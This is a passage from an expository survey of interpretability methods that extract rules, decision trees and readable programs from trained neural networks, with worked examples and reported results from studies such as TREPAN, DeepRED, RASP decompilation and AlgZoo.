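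They also tested a small function they called "rule-plus-exception". It has four inputs and is true whenever A and B are both on, and in one other case. The extracted rules gave the right answer for all 16 combinations of inputs, though the rules took a different form from the original definition. With so few inputs, it is easy to train a network on every case, including the exception.

### Proving that a rule holds

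M-of-N rules and templates approximate the weights, so the network may not always obey the resulting rule. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* describes a method that can prove that a network obeys a rule. The method assumes that the network breaks the rule and looks for a contradiction.

Suppose a unit computes 6x₁ + 2x₂ − 5 from two inputs between 0 and 1, and answers "yes" when the result is positive. We can prove by contradiction that it answers "yes" whenever x₁ is at least 0.9. If the result were zero or less, 2x₂ would have to be −0.4 or less, because 6x₁ is at least 5.4. But x₂ cannot be negative, so the rule holds. If the rule only required x₁ to be at least 0.8, there would be no contradiction, because the result is zero or less when x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is between 0 and 0.1.

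In a larger network, the method gives every unit a validity interval, a range within which its activation must lie. It then works forwards and backwards through the layers, narrowing the intervals with linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest and smallest values that a set of linear constraints allows. If some unit has no possible activation left, no input can break the rule.

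The method never proves a false rule, but it can fail to prove a true one because it analyzes each layer separately. Suppose the activations of two hidden units always add up to 1. If the method uses only the range of each activation, 0 to 1, it has to allow for totals from 0 to 2.

Rules to test can come from individual examples. Thrun started with a single input, for which the network's answer is known, and gradually widened the range of each feature as long as the resulting rule could still be proved. The search can also start with the rule "everything belongs to this class" and split any rule that fails.

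Thrun tried the first approach on a network that had learned how the joint angles of a robot arm determine the position of its tip. The rules had to separate safe positions from ones where the arm would hit the table. One rule was that a position is safe if the second joint angle is at most 90.5 degrees and the third is at most 27.3 degrees. This rule alone covered 17.1 per cent of all positions, but the first ten rules together covered only 30.2 per cent, the first 1,000 covered 61.6 per cent, and 10,000 covered only 84.4 per cent.

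*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) describes an ideal set of rules as one that is always correct and covers the network's behaviour. Thrun's rules are always correct, but they leave gaps near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where each new rule covers very little. In Bullinaria's reading network, the exceptions lay close to such a boundary. If other networks are similar, a method like Thrun's would reach many of the exceptions last. Thrun doubted that every network has an accurate and compact set of rules.

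### What happens to the default

A method that must prove each rule separately rejects any default that has an exception. It can accept the rule that birds fly only if the rule lists every flightless bird as an exception. The subset method also rejects such defaults, because it accepts a combination of inputs only if no other input can override it.

Each of these flat rules is true by itself, so their order doesn't matter, but they repeat the exceptions. For the office door, the flat rules for entry are "escorted and no alarm" and "not a visitor and no alarm", so the alarm exception appears twice.

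The repetition gets much worse when exceptions combine features. Suppose a door opens for everyone except in ten cases, each defined by its own pair of features, such as being a visitor and arriving at night. An ordered list needs 11 lines, one for each exception and a final "allow". A flat rule for "allow" has to exclude all ten exceptions, and it can exclude each one in two ways, by requiring that one feature or the other be absent. This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules with ten conditions each, and none is redundant.

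Hidden units can make flat rules shorter. If the network has a separate hidden unit for each of ten exceptions, one rule can be "allow if none of these ten units is on", and ten more rules can define the units. Towell and Shavlik's rules keep hidden units, but Thrun's can't because they go directly from input to answer.

Flat rules can also make the wrong answer look like the default. Extraction methods usually list the conditions that switch a unit on and treat "off" as the answer in all other cases. For the door with ten exceptions, this produces 1,024 rules for "allow" and makes "deny" look like the default. Listing the conditions that switch the unit off would produce ten short rules, with "allow" as the answer in all other cases. If one list is much shorter, this suggests, but does not prove, that its answer for all other cases is the default.

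### Networks as "typically" statements

Logicians can also write a default as a statement about what is typically true. "Birds typically fly" is true even though penguins do not. In *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks*, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2022) interpret an entire network as a collection of such statements, each with a weight.

In their example, birds typically fly (weight 20), have wings (50) and have feathers (50). Penguins typically are birds (100), are black (50) and do not fly (−70 on flying). Reddy, a red bird with wings and feathers that flies, scores 20 + 50 + 50 = 120 as a bird. Opus has wings and feathers but does not fly, so it scores 50 + 50 = 100. As a penguin, Reddy scores 100 − 70 = 30. If Opus counts as a bird and as black to degree 0.8 each, it scores 80 + 40 = 120 as a penguin. Reddy is therefore a more typical bird than Opus but a less typical penguin.

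Each score is a weighted sum like the one a unit computes, so any trained network can be translated directly. Each unit becomes a category, and each connection becomes a weighted statement about the category's typical members. The translation is no easier to read than the weights, but a logic program can use it to check further statements. For example, "typical members of this category have property D" is true if every input that activates the unit most strongly has property D.

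Giordano and Theseider Dupré tested this on two networks that other researchers had trained on the MONK's problems. In the first problem, the network has to accept a robot if its jacket is red or its head and body have the same shape. The program confirmed that typical accepted robots satisfy this rule. It rejected two narrower versions, one without the red jacket and one without the case where head and body are both octagonal. It also confirmed statements about the hidden units, such as that the inputs that activate the first hidden unit most strongly have either a red jacket or neither a round head nor a round body. The program only checks statements, so Giordano and Theseider Dupré had to propose them.

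Statements about typical cases can hide exceptions. The network for the third problem wrongly rejected some robots. Giordano and Theseider Dupré rounded every activation to a fixed number of levels. With two levels, on and off, the program rightly did not confirm that typical rejected robots fail the rule for acceptance. With six levels, it confirmed the statement, because only the most firmly rejected robots then counted as typical, and none of the wrongly rejected robots were among them.

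### When rules really are defaults and exceptions

A set of rules can look like defaults and exceptions without behaving logically as such. The requirement by Madzime and Meyer that conflicting rules differ in specificity is called strict global exception closure. It applies to rules whose conditions are joined by "and" and whose answers are 0 or 1. Suppose one rule has condition B and another has condition C, and they give opposite answers. The requirement is:

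if some input can satisfy both B and C, then B ⊂ C or C ⊂ B

Here B ⊂ C means that C contains everything in B and at least one further requirement. These three rules meet the condition:

- bird: flies
- bird and penguin: does not fly
- bird and injured: does not fly

Each exception adds a requirement to the default. An injured penguin matches both exceptions, but they agree, so there is no conflict. If the last rule were just "injured: does not fly", the set would fail the test, because an injured bird would match both "bird" and "injured", and neither condition contains the other. The second rule has to mention "bird" for the same reason, since the test uses only the conditions as written, not the fact that penguins are birds.

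When a set of rules meets the condition, the most specific matching rule always gives a clear answer. Madzime and Meyer translate each rule into a "typically" statement and prove that three established systems of default reasoning (rational closure, lexicographic closure and System W) all give the same answer as the rules on every input whose features are all known. These systems can disagree about other sets of statements.

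The proof for the first two systems depends on ranking conditions by how exceptional they are. If we treat the three bird rules as strict laws, a penguin must both fly and not fly, so "bird and penguin" is impossible. "Bird" alone is still possible, so it gets rank 0. Without the rank 0 rule, "bird and penguin" becomes possible and gets rank 1. In any rule set that meets the condition, a rule's rank equals its depth in the default hierarchy, as long as every rule decides at least one case. A default whose exceptions cover all its cases would break the ranking, so Madzime and Meyer remove such rules first.

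Madzime and Meyer obtained rules of this kind from decision trees. An ordinary tree produces a rule only at the end of each branch, and these rules never apply to the same case, so none can be an exception to another. Madzime and Meyer also took a rule from each earlier point where the majority answer changed. On a mushroom dataset, this gave 14 rules with eight pairs of defaults and exceptions, and 99.9 per cent accuracy. On a dataset of bank customers, 38 rules reached 89.7 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent for a full tree with more than 6,000 rules. But 88.3 per cent of the customers belonged to the same class, so always predicting that class would have been almost as accurate. The 38 rules also correctly identified fewer of the remaining customers than the full tree did.

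Madzime and Meyer's procedure could be applied to a tree induced from a neural network's answers, although they did not extract rules from networks themselves. The condition would then show whether the extracted rules form a proper default hierarchy, but not that the network uses the same hierarchy. A flat list of rules that all give the same answer passes automatically, because none of them conflict. Two equivalent hierarchies with opposite defaults can also both pass. For example, "birds fly, but penguins do not" and "birds do not fly, but birds other than penguins do" give the same answer for every bird.

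## Trees learned by questioning the network, and how to test them

Researchers can also extract rules without examining a network's weights, by giving it new inputs and recording its outputs. They can test as many inputs as they like, including combinations that are rare in the training data. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik) describes TREPAN, a program that uses these outputs to grow a decision tree that imitates the network. TREPAN needs only the outputs, so it works on any kind of classifier. Craven also applied it to groups of networks and to a network that controls elevators in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996).

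### How TREPAN grows a tree

1. **Relabel the data.** The network labels every training example, and its answers replace the correct ones.
2. **Choose a branch to extend.** For each unfinished branch, TREPAN estimates its reach, the share of all inputs that arrive there, and its fidelity, the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. It extends the branch with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity).
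3. **Ask more questions.** If fewer than 1,000 examples reach the branch, TREPAN makes up more. It draws each feature's value at random, according to how common the values are in the training data, but keeps to the tests that lead to the branch. The network labels these examples too.
4. **Choose a test.** TREPAN finds the single condition that best separates the network's answers. It then tries to turn this condition into an M-of-N rule by adding further conditions, with or without raising M.
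5. **Decide where to stop.** A new branch ends in an answer if TREPAN is 95 per cent confident that the network gives at least 95 per cent of the inputs there the same answer. The whole tree can have at most 15 tests.

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a widely used program that grows trees directly from data. The table gives percentages on new examples. The last column follows from their figures but is not in their paper.

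| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Fidelity where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 90 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 40 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 58 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 83 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree used 10 tests, compared with 155 for C4.5's. A program that learned M-of-N trees directly from the data was less accurate than TREPAN on all four tasks, so the use of M-of-N tests does not explain TREPAN's advantage.

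The promoters illustrate how the last column is calculated. The network was wrong on 9.4 per cent of examples and the tree on 12.4 per cent, a total of 21.8. With only two possible answers, they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, which happened on 14.3 per cent of examples. Subtracting this from the total leaves 7.5, which counts each shared mistake twice, so they shared mistakes on 3.75 per cent of examples, or 40 per cent of the network's mistakes. The tree copied most of what the network got right but less than half of what it got wrong. The M-of-N rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted from weights had a similar weakness.

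TREPAN has a clear advantage over C4.5 in finding exceptions. If only 50 of 1,000 people at the office door are visitors, C4.5 has 50 examples from which to learn that escorted visitors may enter, while TREPAN can generate as many as it needs. But TREPAN has to reach the right branch first, and it may stop splitting too early if the exceptions are rare. Suppose the first test separates birds from other animals, and one bird in a thousand is a penguin. The network classifies 99.9 per cent of birds as flying, so TREPAN ends the branch there and never finds the penguins. A stricter stopping rule would help but require many more questions.

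### Learning defaults directly

No branch of an ordinary decision tree overrides another, so the tree contains no defaults. FOLD-RM (Wang, Shakerin and Gupta, 2022) instead learns rules with exceptions. To learn which animals fly, the program starts with "everything flies" and adds the most informative condition, such as being a bird. Once the rule covers few enough non-flying animals relative to flying ones, the program looks for exceptions by treating the birds that do not fly as the examples to cover and the birds that do as the examples to avoid. It learns a rule for the non-flying birds in the same way, and that rule can have its own exceptions. The result is "an animal flies if it is a bird and not a penguin".

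Wang and colleagues trained FOLD-RM on ordinary data, but it could learn from a network's answers as TREPAN does. The default in its rules would still come from how FOLD-RM builds them, since it starts from whichever answer it has to explain. The rules therefore could not show which answer is the network's default.

### Extracting rules layer by layer

Zilke's *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks* develops DeepRED, which also learns from recorded examples but uses the hidden units. DeepRED first runs C4.5 to describe the output in terms of the last hidden layer, then describes each condition it found in terms of the layer before, and so on back to the input. Finally, it joins the rules.

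Suppose the output is "yes" if h₁ is at most 0.6 and h₂ is above 0.5. The first condition holds when input x is at most 0.4. The second holds when x is above 0.5, or when x is at most 0.5 and input y is "a" or "b". Combining these conditions gives three candidate rules. DeepRED deletes the one that requires x to be both at most 0.4 and above 0.5, which is impossible. Under the other two, the output is "yes" if x is at most 0.4 and y is "a" or "b".

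This approach works well when each layer does a simple part of the job. Zilke built a network by hand that determines whether an odd number of its eight inputs are on, by combining the inputs in pairs. Given 150 of the 256 possible input combinations, DeepRED produced rules that matched the network on all the others. C4.5, trained on the network's answers alone, did no better than guessing, because knowing any single input doesn't help predict the answer. DeepRED's rules had 1,024 conditions in total, though, because ordinary if-then rules cannot express this function more briefly.

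On other networks, joining the rules often produced too many to handle. Of 141 runs, 46 per cent ran out of memory or time. One successful run, on a network that recognised a handwritten digit, produced rules with 120,426 conditions and 94 per cent fidelity. C4.5 achieved about the same fidelity with eight conditions.

In another of Zilke's tests, DeepRED missed an exception. The data came from a decision list with five inputs, in which the answer was 1 by default and 2 in three exceptions. The network had learned the list with 99.4 per cent accuracy. DeepRED's best short rule set had 12 conditions and a fidelity of about 93 per cent, but Zilke could not find the third exception in it. That exception depended on whether x₃ was greater than x₄ and x₄ greater than x₅. A pruning step, which removes inputs that have little effect on accuracy, had already discarded x₄ and x₅. If the inputs were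 evenly spread, as the description of the data suggests, this exception decides about 7 per cent of cases and so could account for nearly all the disagreement between the rules and the network.

The program in *Deriving equivalent symbol-based decision models from feedforward neural networks* (Seidel and Borghoff, 2025) runs the network on one input and works backwards from the answer. It keeps a connection only if its contribution, the activation multiplied by the weight, is large enough both in absolute terms and as a share of the receiving unit's total. The remaining connections form one path from input to answer, and the program merges the paths for many inputs into a tree.

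This could be a poor way to find a default that depends on inactive units. In the mushroom network, most edible mushrooms leave all four hidden units close to zero, so none contributes much to the answer. The program would drop those units' connections, even though the network answers "edible" because the units are inactive. Seidel and Borghoff call the resulting trees equivalent to the network, but they leave measuring fidelity to future work. They also note that raising the threshold makes the paths clearer but less accurate.

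### Networks as exact trees

Every network with rectifier units has an exactly equivalent tree. A rectifier is piecewise linear (its graph is made of straight pieces), so once we know which hidden units are on, the network's output is a single weighted sum of the inputs. A tree can therefore test whether each unit is on, one at a time, and store the matching sum at the end of each branch.

Take the door that denies visitors at night and anyone carrying equipment on an expired permit. Its hidden units compute φ(visitor + night − 1) and φ(equipment + expired − 1), and its score is 1 − 2h₁ − 2h₂. The exact tree has four leaves:

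| First unit | Second unit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 1 |
| on | off | 3 − 2·visitor − 2·night |
| off | on | 3 − 2·equipment − 2·expired |
| on | on | 5 − 2·(visitor + night + equipment + expired) |

With yes-or-no inputs, the four leaves have scores of 1, −1, −1 and −3. The first leaf is the default, the next two are the exceptions, and the last is the case where both exceptions apply.

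*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward network of rectifier units has an exact tree, and *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a procedure that builds one from the weights and biases. The tree can be too large to read, because each extra unit can double the number of branches. A network with *M* hidden units can have up to 2ᴹ patterns of on and off, which allows about a million leaves for 20 units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, use this growth to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves using only *M* units.

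However, many on-off patterns may be impossible. With two inputs, each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off where the input crosses a straight line, and 100 lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ patterns that 100 units could otherwise form. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to keep the tree small. Its program adds a test for a unit only if some inputs reaching that point in the tree switch the unit on and others leave it off. The paper proves that the tree's size then grows only polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer. In two small control tasks, checking the tree's safety was faster than checking the network's, by up to 21 times for driving a car out of a valley and up to twice for balancing a pole.

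An exact tree agrees with the network on every exception, but it may not show them clearly. Each test is a weighted sum of many inputs, and one exception may be spread over thousands of leaves. The order of the tests is also weak evidence of priority, because all the units in a layer compute at the same time and the tree could test them in any order.

### What fidelity hides

Because exact trees are usually too large to read, researchers settle for approximate ones and measure their fidelity, which depends on the test inputs as much as on the rules. If a share *q* of those inputs are exceptions, then

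fidelity = (1 − q) · (fidelity on other cases) + q · (fidelity on exceptions)

When *q* is small, the second term contributes little. For the mushroom network, the single rule "edible if all four hidden units are inactive, otherwise poisonous" agrees with the network on 7,980 of 8,124 descriptions, or 98.2 per cent, provided that no mushroom labelled poisonous leaves all four units inactive. That is higher than any fidelity in the TREPAN table, but reporting fidelity separately for the 144 exceptions shows that the rule gets all of them wrong, while agreeing with the network on every other case.

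Researchers should therefore report the two figures separately and test each rule on inputs built so that the rule changes the answer. To test "if escorted, allow" at the office door, we need an escorted visitor with the alarm off. An escorted employee would get in anyway, so the network could pass that test without having the rule. We should then remove the visitor's escort and check that the network denies entry.

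Building inputs also takes much less work than finding them by random sampling. If a network follows a rule on 300 random inputs of the relevant kind without failing, we can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 1 per cent of such inputs. If one bird in a thousand is a penguin, we would need to pick about 300,000 birds at random to find 300 penguins. The built inputs have to be realistic, because a network's answers to impossible combinations may be a poor guide to how it handles real ones.

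Such tests can only check exceptions that someone has thought of. To find the others, researchers need to examine the cases where the rules and the network disagree, not just count them. In the mushroom example, the 144 disagreements would fall into three groups with distinctive features, strongly suggesting that three rules are missing.

### Accurate networks with missing conditions

High agreement can also lead researchers to credit a network with a rule it never learned. Trevor Bench-Capon showed this in 1993 with an invented welfare benefit that helps pensioners visit a spouse in hospital. A person qualifies only by meeting all six conditions:

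- being at least 60 for a woman or 65 for a man;
- having paid at least four of the last five contributions;
- being the patient's spouse;
- not being absent from the United Kingdom;
- having less than £3,000 in capital;
- living less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if an out-patient.

Bench-Capon trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers on 2,400 cases, half of them eligible. Each case had 12 relevant features and 52 irrelevant ones. All three networks classified about 99 per cent of new cases correctly. But when he varied one condition at a time and kept the others satisfied, he found that the networks had not learned the conditions on age and distance.

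The training data did not require the networks to learn all six conditions. Each ineligible case failed one chosen condition, but its other features were random, so on average it failed 4.1 conditions. Checking four of the six was enough to classify 98.95 per cent of cases correctly. Bench-Capon then made new data in which each ineligible person failed exactly one condition. The original networks got only 72 to 77 per cent of these cases right. Networks with one or two hidden layers trained on the new data got 98 per cent right, though they still put the age limits at about 45 and 50 instead of 60 and 65. Training failed to converge for the network with three hidden layers.

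Steging and colleagues (2021) published a replication with modern methods and larger datasets. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2022) extended it in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*. They also built separate tests for the age and distance conditions, in which every other condition was met. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of the networks with one hidden layer.

| Training data | Cases failing one or more conditions | Cases failing exactly one | Age test | Distance test |
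|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 cases, one or more failures | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 2,400 cases, exactly one failure | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 cases, one or more failures | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 50,000 cases, exactly one failure | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

The first networks scored almost exactly 50 per cent on the distance test, which is what a network that ignored distance would score by approving everyone. Twenty times as much data of the same kind helped only a little, but changing which cases the data contained helped much more. The networks could learn both conditions, since they also did so almost perfectly when there were no others.

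These accuracies are also fidelities, because they measure how often a network agrees with the six-condition rule. If a researcher guessed that the first network followed this rule, the guess would have a fidelity of 99 per cent on ordinary test cases but would do no better than chance on the distance test.

Steging and colleagues found a similar gap with a real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for damage they caused. The rules use ten yes-or-no features and include exceptions, such as a justification for an otherwise unlawful act. Networks trained on 500 cases were about 98 per cent accurate. They handled unlawfulness well, including its exceptions, but made little use of imputability, the requirement that the act can be attributed to the person. In cases that met every condition except imputability, the networks with three hidden layers should have output 0 but averaged 0.875.

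The training data again explain much of this. Of the 1,024 possible cases, only 16 fail on imputability alone. A training set of 500 would contain about four of these, compared with about 15 cases that fail on unlawfulness alone. Networks trained on 5,000 cases, which covered practically every possibility, learned both conditions almost perfectly.

A network can use the right features and still apply the wrong rule to them, as Bench-Capon's did when it put the pension age for women at 45. Knowing which features a network uses is therefore not enough. *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, a follow-up study of the welfare networks by Steging, Renooij and Verheij, used SHAP and LIME, two popular methods that estimate how much each feature affects an answer. The study found which features mattered and how this changed with the training data.

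## Recovering programs from small trained networks

Rules and trees suit a network with a fixed set of inputs. A transformer or a recurrent network applies the same steps to sequences of any length, so a program describes it better. Decompilation translates a network's weights into a readable program that computes the same outputs. It has worked for some small transformers, but researchers still cannot fully explain a network with 432 weights.

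### A language for transformers

RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. *Select* compares positions in the text and sets how much weight each one gives to itself and to earlier positions. *Aggregate* uses these weights to average some quantity over the positions. Together, they correspond to an attention head. An *element-wise* operation changes the values at each position separately, like an MLP.

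Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, recovered a three-line program from a transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string. In plain words, it runs:

1. Average the characters over all positions, giving every position the same weight.
2. Use each character's share of the average as its score.
3. Answer with the character that has the highest score.

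For the string "b a b c b", the first line gives 0.2 for *a*, 0.6 for *b* and 0.2 for *c*, so the answer is *b*.

Another program copies a string in which no character occurs twice:

1. At every position, fetch the character just before it and store it.
2. Find the position whose stored character matches the current one, and fetch the character there.
3. Give that character a high score.
4. Add a constant that favours the marker for the end of the text.

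Suppose the string is "c a b" and the network has just written "c". The second line finds the position after "c" in the original string, which holds "a", so the network writes "a" next. This is a staged test, because the first line stores a result that the second line uses. The last line is a default, so the network stops unless some character scores higher than the end marker.

A program for sorting numbers also ends by default. At each step it gives the most weight to numbers slightly larger than the current one, then picks the one with the most weight. If no larger number exists, the weight spreads over many numbers, and an element-wise operation turns this pattern into the end marker.

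### How the decompiler works

Huang and colleagues start by rewriting the whole transformer as a program in their own dialect of RASP. At the first layer, the row of numbers at each position is the sum of a part for the token and a part for its position. An attention head scores a pair of positions by multiplying two such sums, which gives four terms, as in (a + b)(c + d). Each term becomes a line of the program, and the four lines compare tokens with tokens, tokens with positions, positions with tokens, and positions with positions. The variables in these lines therefore have a clear meaning, unlike the numbers in the network's own rows.

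Transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales each row of numbers by the row's own spread. The decompiler replaces this with a fixed scaling, so the rewriting is exact only if the replacement hardly changes the network's answers.

Later layers combine more terms, so the program soon becomes enormous. For the most frequent character, the program has 56 lines for a network with one layer of four attention heads and 16,201,616 lines for a network with four such layers.

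The second stage shortens the program. The decompiler puts an adjustable gate on each part and trains the gates to remove as many parts as possible while keeping the output close to the network's. It removes whole groups of lines first, so it never writes out all 16 million. It shortened the programs for both most-frequent-character networks to three lines each.

Finally, the decompiler tries to replace the remaining tables of numbers with operations from a library, such as "same token", "previous position" or "keep only the largest value". If none fits well enough, a researcher has to work out what the table does from its inputs and outputs, as with the element-wise operation in the sorting program.

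### Where decompilation succeeded

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on sequences of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 150. They expected to find short programs only in networks that still worked on the longer sequences, because earlier theory had linked this ability to simple RASP programs. For each task, they kept the network that performed best on long sequences. They counted the decompilation as a success if the program matched the network on at least 90 per cent of random inputs, where a match meant agreeing at every position that counted in training.

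| Kind of task | Worked on longer sequences | Of these, decompiled | Failed on longer sequences | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The programs for nested brackets show how a network can count using only averages. One program handles a language in which brackets may be nested up to four deep. It averages all the tokens so far, including a marker that occurs once, at the start. After "((", the averages are one third for the marker, two thirds for opening brackets and zero for closing ones. Dividing two thirds by the marker's one third gives two, the number of open brackets. The program allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the text if none is.

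Huang and colleagues regard the failures as informative, because a network that breaks down on longer sequences probably relies on a tangle of shortcuts instead of a short program. That may be right for the six tasks in the last two columns, but the failures on the other five languages show that the method can also miss networks that generalise well. The decompiler handled bracket languages with maximum depths of two, four and 12, but failed at depth three because the fixed scaling changed the network's answers too much. It seems unlikely that only the depth-three network lacks a simple procedure. The researchers also recovered programs from some of the networks that failed on longer sequences when they compared program and network only on sequences of the training length.

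The programs are better evidence about a network's procedure than a TREPAN tree, which reproduces only the network's answers. Each line of a program starts as part of the network's computation, and the program still works without the other parts. Programs can also differ between networks that do the same task. For strings in which no pair of neighbouring characters repeats, the decompiler found one program that records groups of three characters and another that uses only select and aggregate. However, the decompiler retrains some element-wise operations and adjusts some tables during simplification, so a program may partly reflect what the decompiler learned from the network's answers.

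A 90 per cent match on random inputs is a weak test for rare exceptions. The gates could easily remove a line that matters only for one, much as M-of-N extraction can drop a group of weights. None of the tasks described here has a rare exception like carrying through a row of 9s, so the results do not show whether the decompiler would keep one.

### A transformer built to be read

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this work by changing the network before training. Its Discrete Transformer keeps a list of separate numbers at each position instead of a row in which many features overlap. Each part of the network appends its result to the list without changing earlier entries.

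Training also selects the inputs to each part. Early in training, a part reads a blend of all the numbers on the list. As a setting called the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1, the blend narrows until the part reads one particular number for each input. An attention head ends up copying a single value from one position, and each small MLP usually combines two numbers.

The researchers then recover the program part by part. For each attention head, they check whether it always copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent value. For each MLP, they use symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the MLP's recorded inputs and outputs. They join these pieces into Python code, working backwards from the answer.

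One network learned to output the larger of the last two numbers. After simplification, its formula is

max(new, old) = old + φ(new − old)

where φ is the rectifier. With an old value of 3 and a new value of 5, this gives 3 + 2 = 5. With a new value of 1, the rectifier gives zero and the answer stays 3. The old value is the default, and the second term overrides it only when the new value is larger.

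The extracted programs scored 100 per cent on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. On the other four, they scored 99 per cent on adding binary numbers, 98 on balanced brackets, 67 on a task involving division by three and 2 on the motion of a particle in a magnetic field. An earlier method for recurrent networks, MIPS, scored 100 per cent on 21 of the same tasks. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average, which MIPS could not.

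We can infer little from these programs about how an ordinary transformer would do the same tasks, because a network's design strongly influences the procedure it learns. When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs from the network that finds the larger number, it gave the same answers but no longer used the formula above. Instead, it learned to use an attention head that copies the larger value directly. They also acknowledge that restricting the parts this way limits what a network can compute, since combining information from many positions may need more layers as the sequence grows.

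### Holding a number until the next one arrives

*AlgZoo* is a collection of ordinary recurrent networks and transformers with only 8 to 1,408 parameters. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that looks for ways to predict from a model's weights what it will do, released it in January 2026. The researchers argue that the field has spent too little effort on fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partly understanding extremely complex ones.

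The networks they have studied most read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. At each step, a network updates its hidden units by the rule

new h = φ(W·h + v·x)

where x is the latest number, h is the row of hidden activations, and W and v hold the weights. The activations start at zero and there are no biases. After the last number, the output weights turn the activations into one score for each position.

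For a sequence of two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. While studying a trained network, the researchers found weights for two hidden units that solve this task perfectly:

new h₁ = φ(−h₁ + h₂ + x)

new h₂ = φ(h₁ − h₂ − x)

The score for the first position is h₁ − h₂, and the score for the second is h₂ − h₁. On the inputs 2 and 1, the network runs as follows:

| Step | h₁ | h₂ |
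|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After reading 2 | φ(0 + 0 + 2) = 2 | φ(0 − 0 − 2) = 0 |
| After reading 1 | φ(−2 + 0 + 1) = 0 | φ(2 − 0 − 1) = 1 |

In the first step, h₁ stores the 2. In the second, the weights subtract the new number from the stored one, and the sign of the difference determines the answer. The scores are −1 for the first position and 1 for the second, so the network correctly picks the second number. On the inputs 1 and 2, the final activations are 1 and 0, and the network picks the first number.

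The network needs two units because a rectifier cannot output a negative number. If the first number is −2, h₁ is 0 and h₂ stores the 2. After inputs *a* and *b* of any sign, h₁ holds φ(b − a) and h₂ holds φ(a − b). The score for the first position is therefore b − a, which is positive exactly when the first number is smaller.

### Estimating accuracy without running the network

The Center proposes a strict standard for explaining a trained network. An explanation should let someone estimate the network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as they could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, had already looked for such an estimate for a small model trained to output the largest of its inputs.

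Random sampling is hard to beat for estimating a network's accuracy. If a network is right 95.3 per cent of the time, 1,000 random sequences give an estimate with a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points. One good guess about one network would not count as beating this, so the researchers suggest averaging the error over many versions of the network with noise added to the weights.

An estimate from the weights could do much better than sampling for rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a hypothetical example in which an output counts as a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so finding one case by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, using about three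 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

An explanation could meet the standard trivially by including the right number. To rule this out, the Center's general version requires the explanation to help answer many randomly chosen questions about the network. The explanation could still be as long as the network itself and usable only by an algorithm, so meeting the standard would not necessarily give researchers a list of defaults and exceptions.

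Like fidelity, an estimate of overall accuracy can hide rare exceptions, so researchers would need a separate estimate for those inputs.

### Networks with 10 and 32 parameters

The trained version of the two-unit network has 10 parameters and makes about one mistake in 13,000 inputs. The Alignment Research Center derived this error rate from the weights. Rescaling the hidden units, which does not affect the answers, gives weights with the same signs as the hand-built network's.

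The units are rectifiers, so the difference between the two scores is piecewise linear. For inputs x₀ and x₁, it equals a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the inputs fall into. Checking which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that the network is always right in four of the regions.

The other two regions contain the line where the inputs are equal. There the coefficients should be equal too, but they differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore changes its answer along a line about 1/4,096 of a radian away from the correct one, and it makes mistakes only between the two lines. The inputs come from a normal distribution, which makes every direction from the origin equally likely. Counting the gap on both sides of the origin, the error rate is

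2 × (1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate, so the explanation easily meets the standard.

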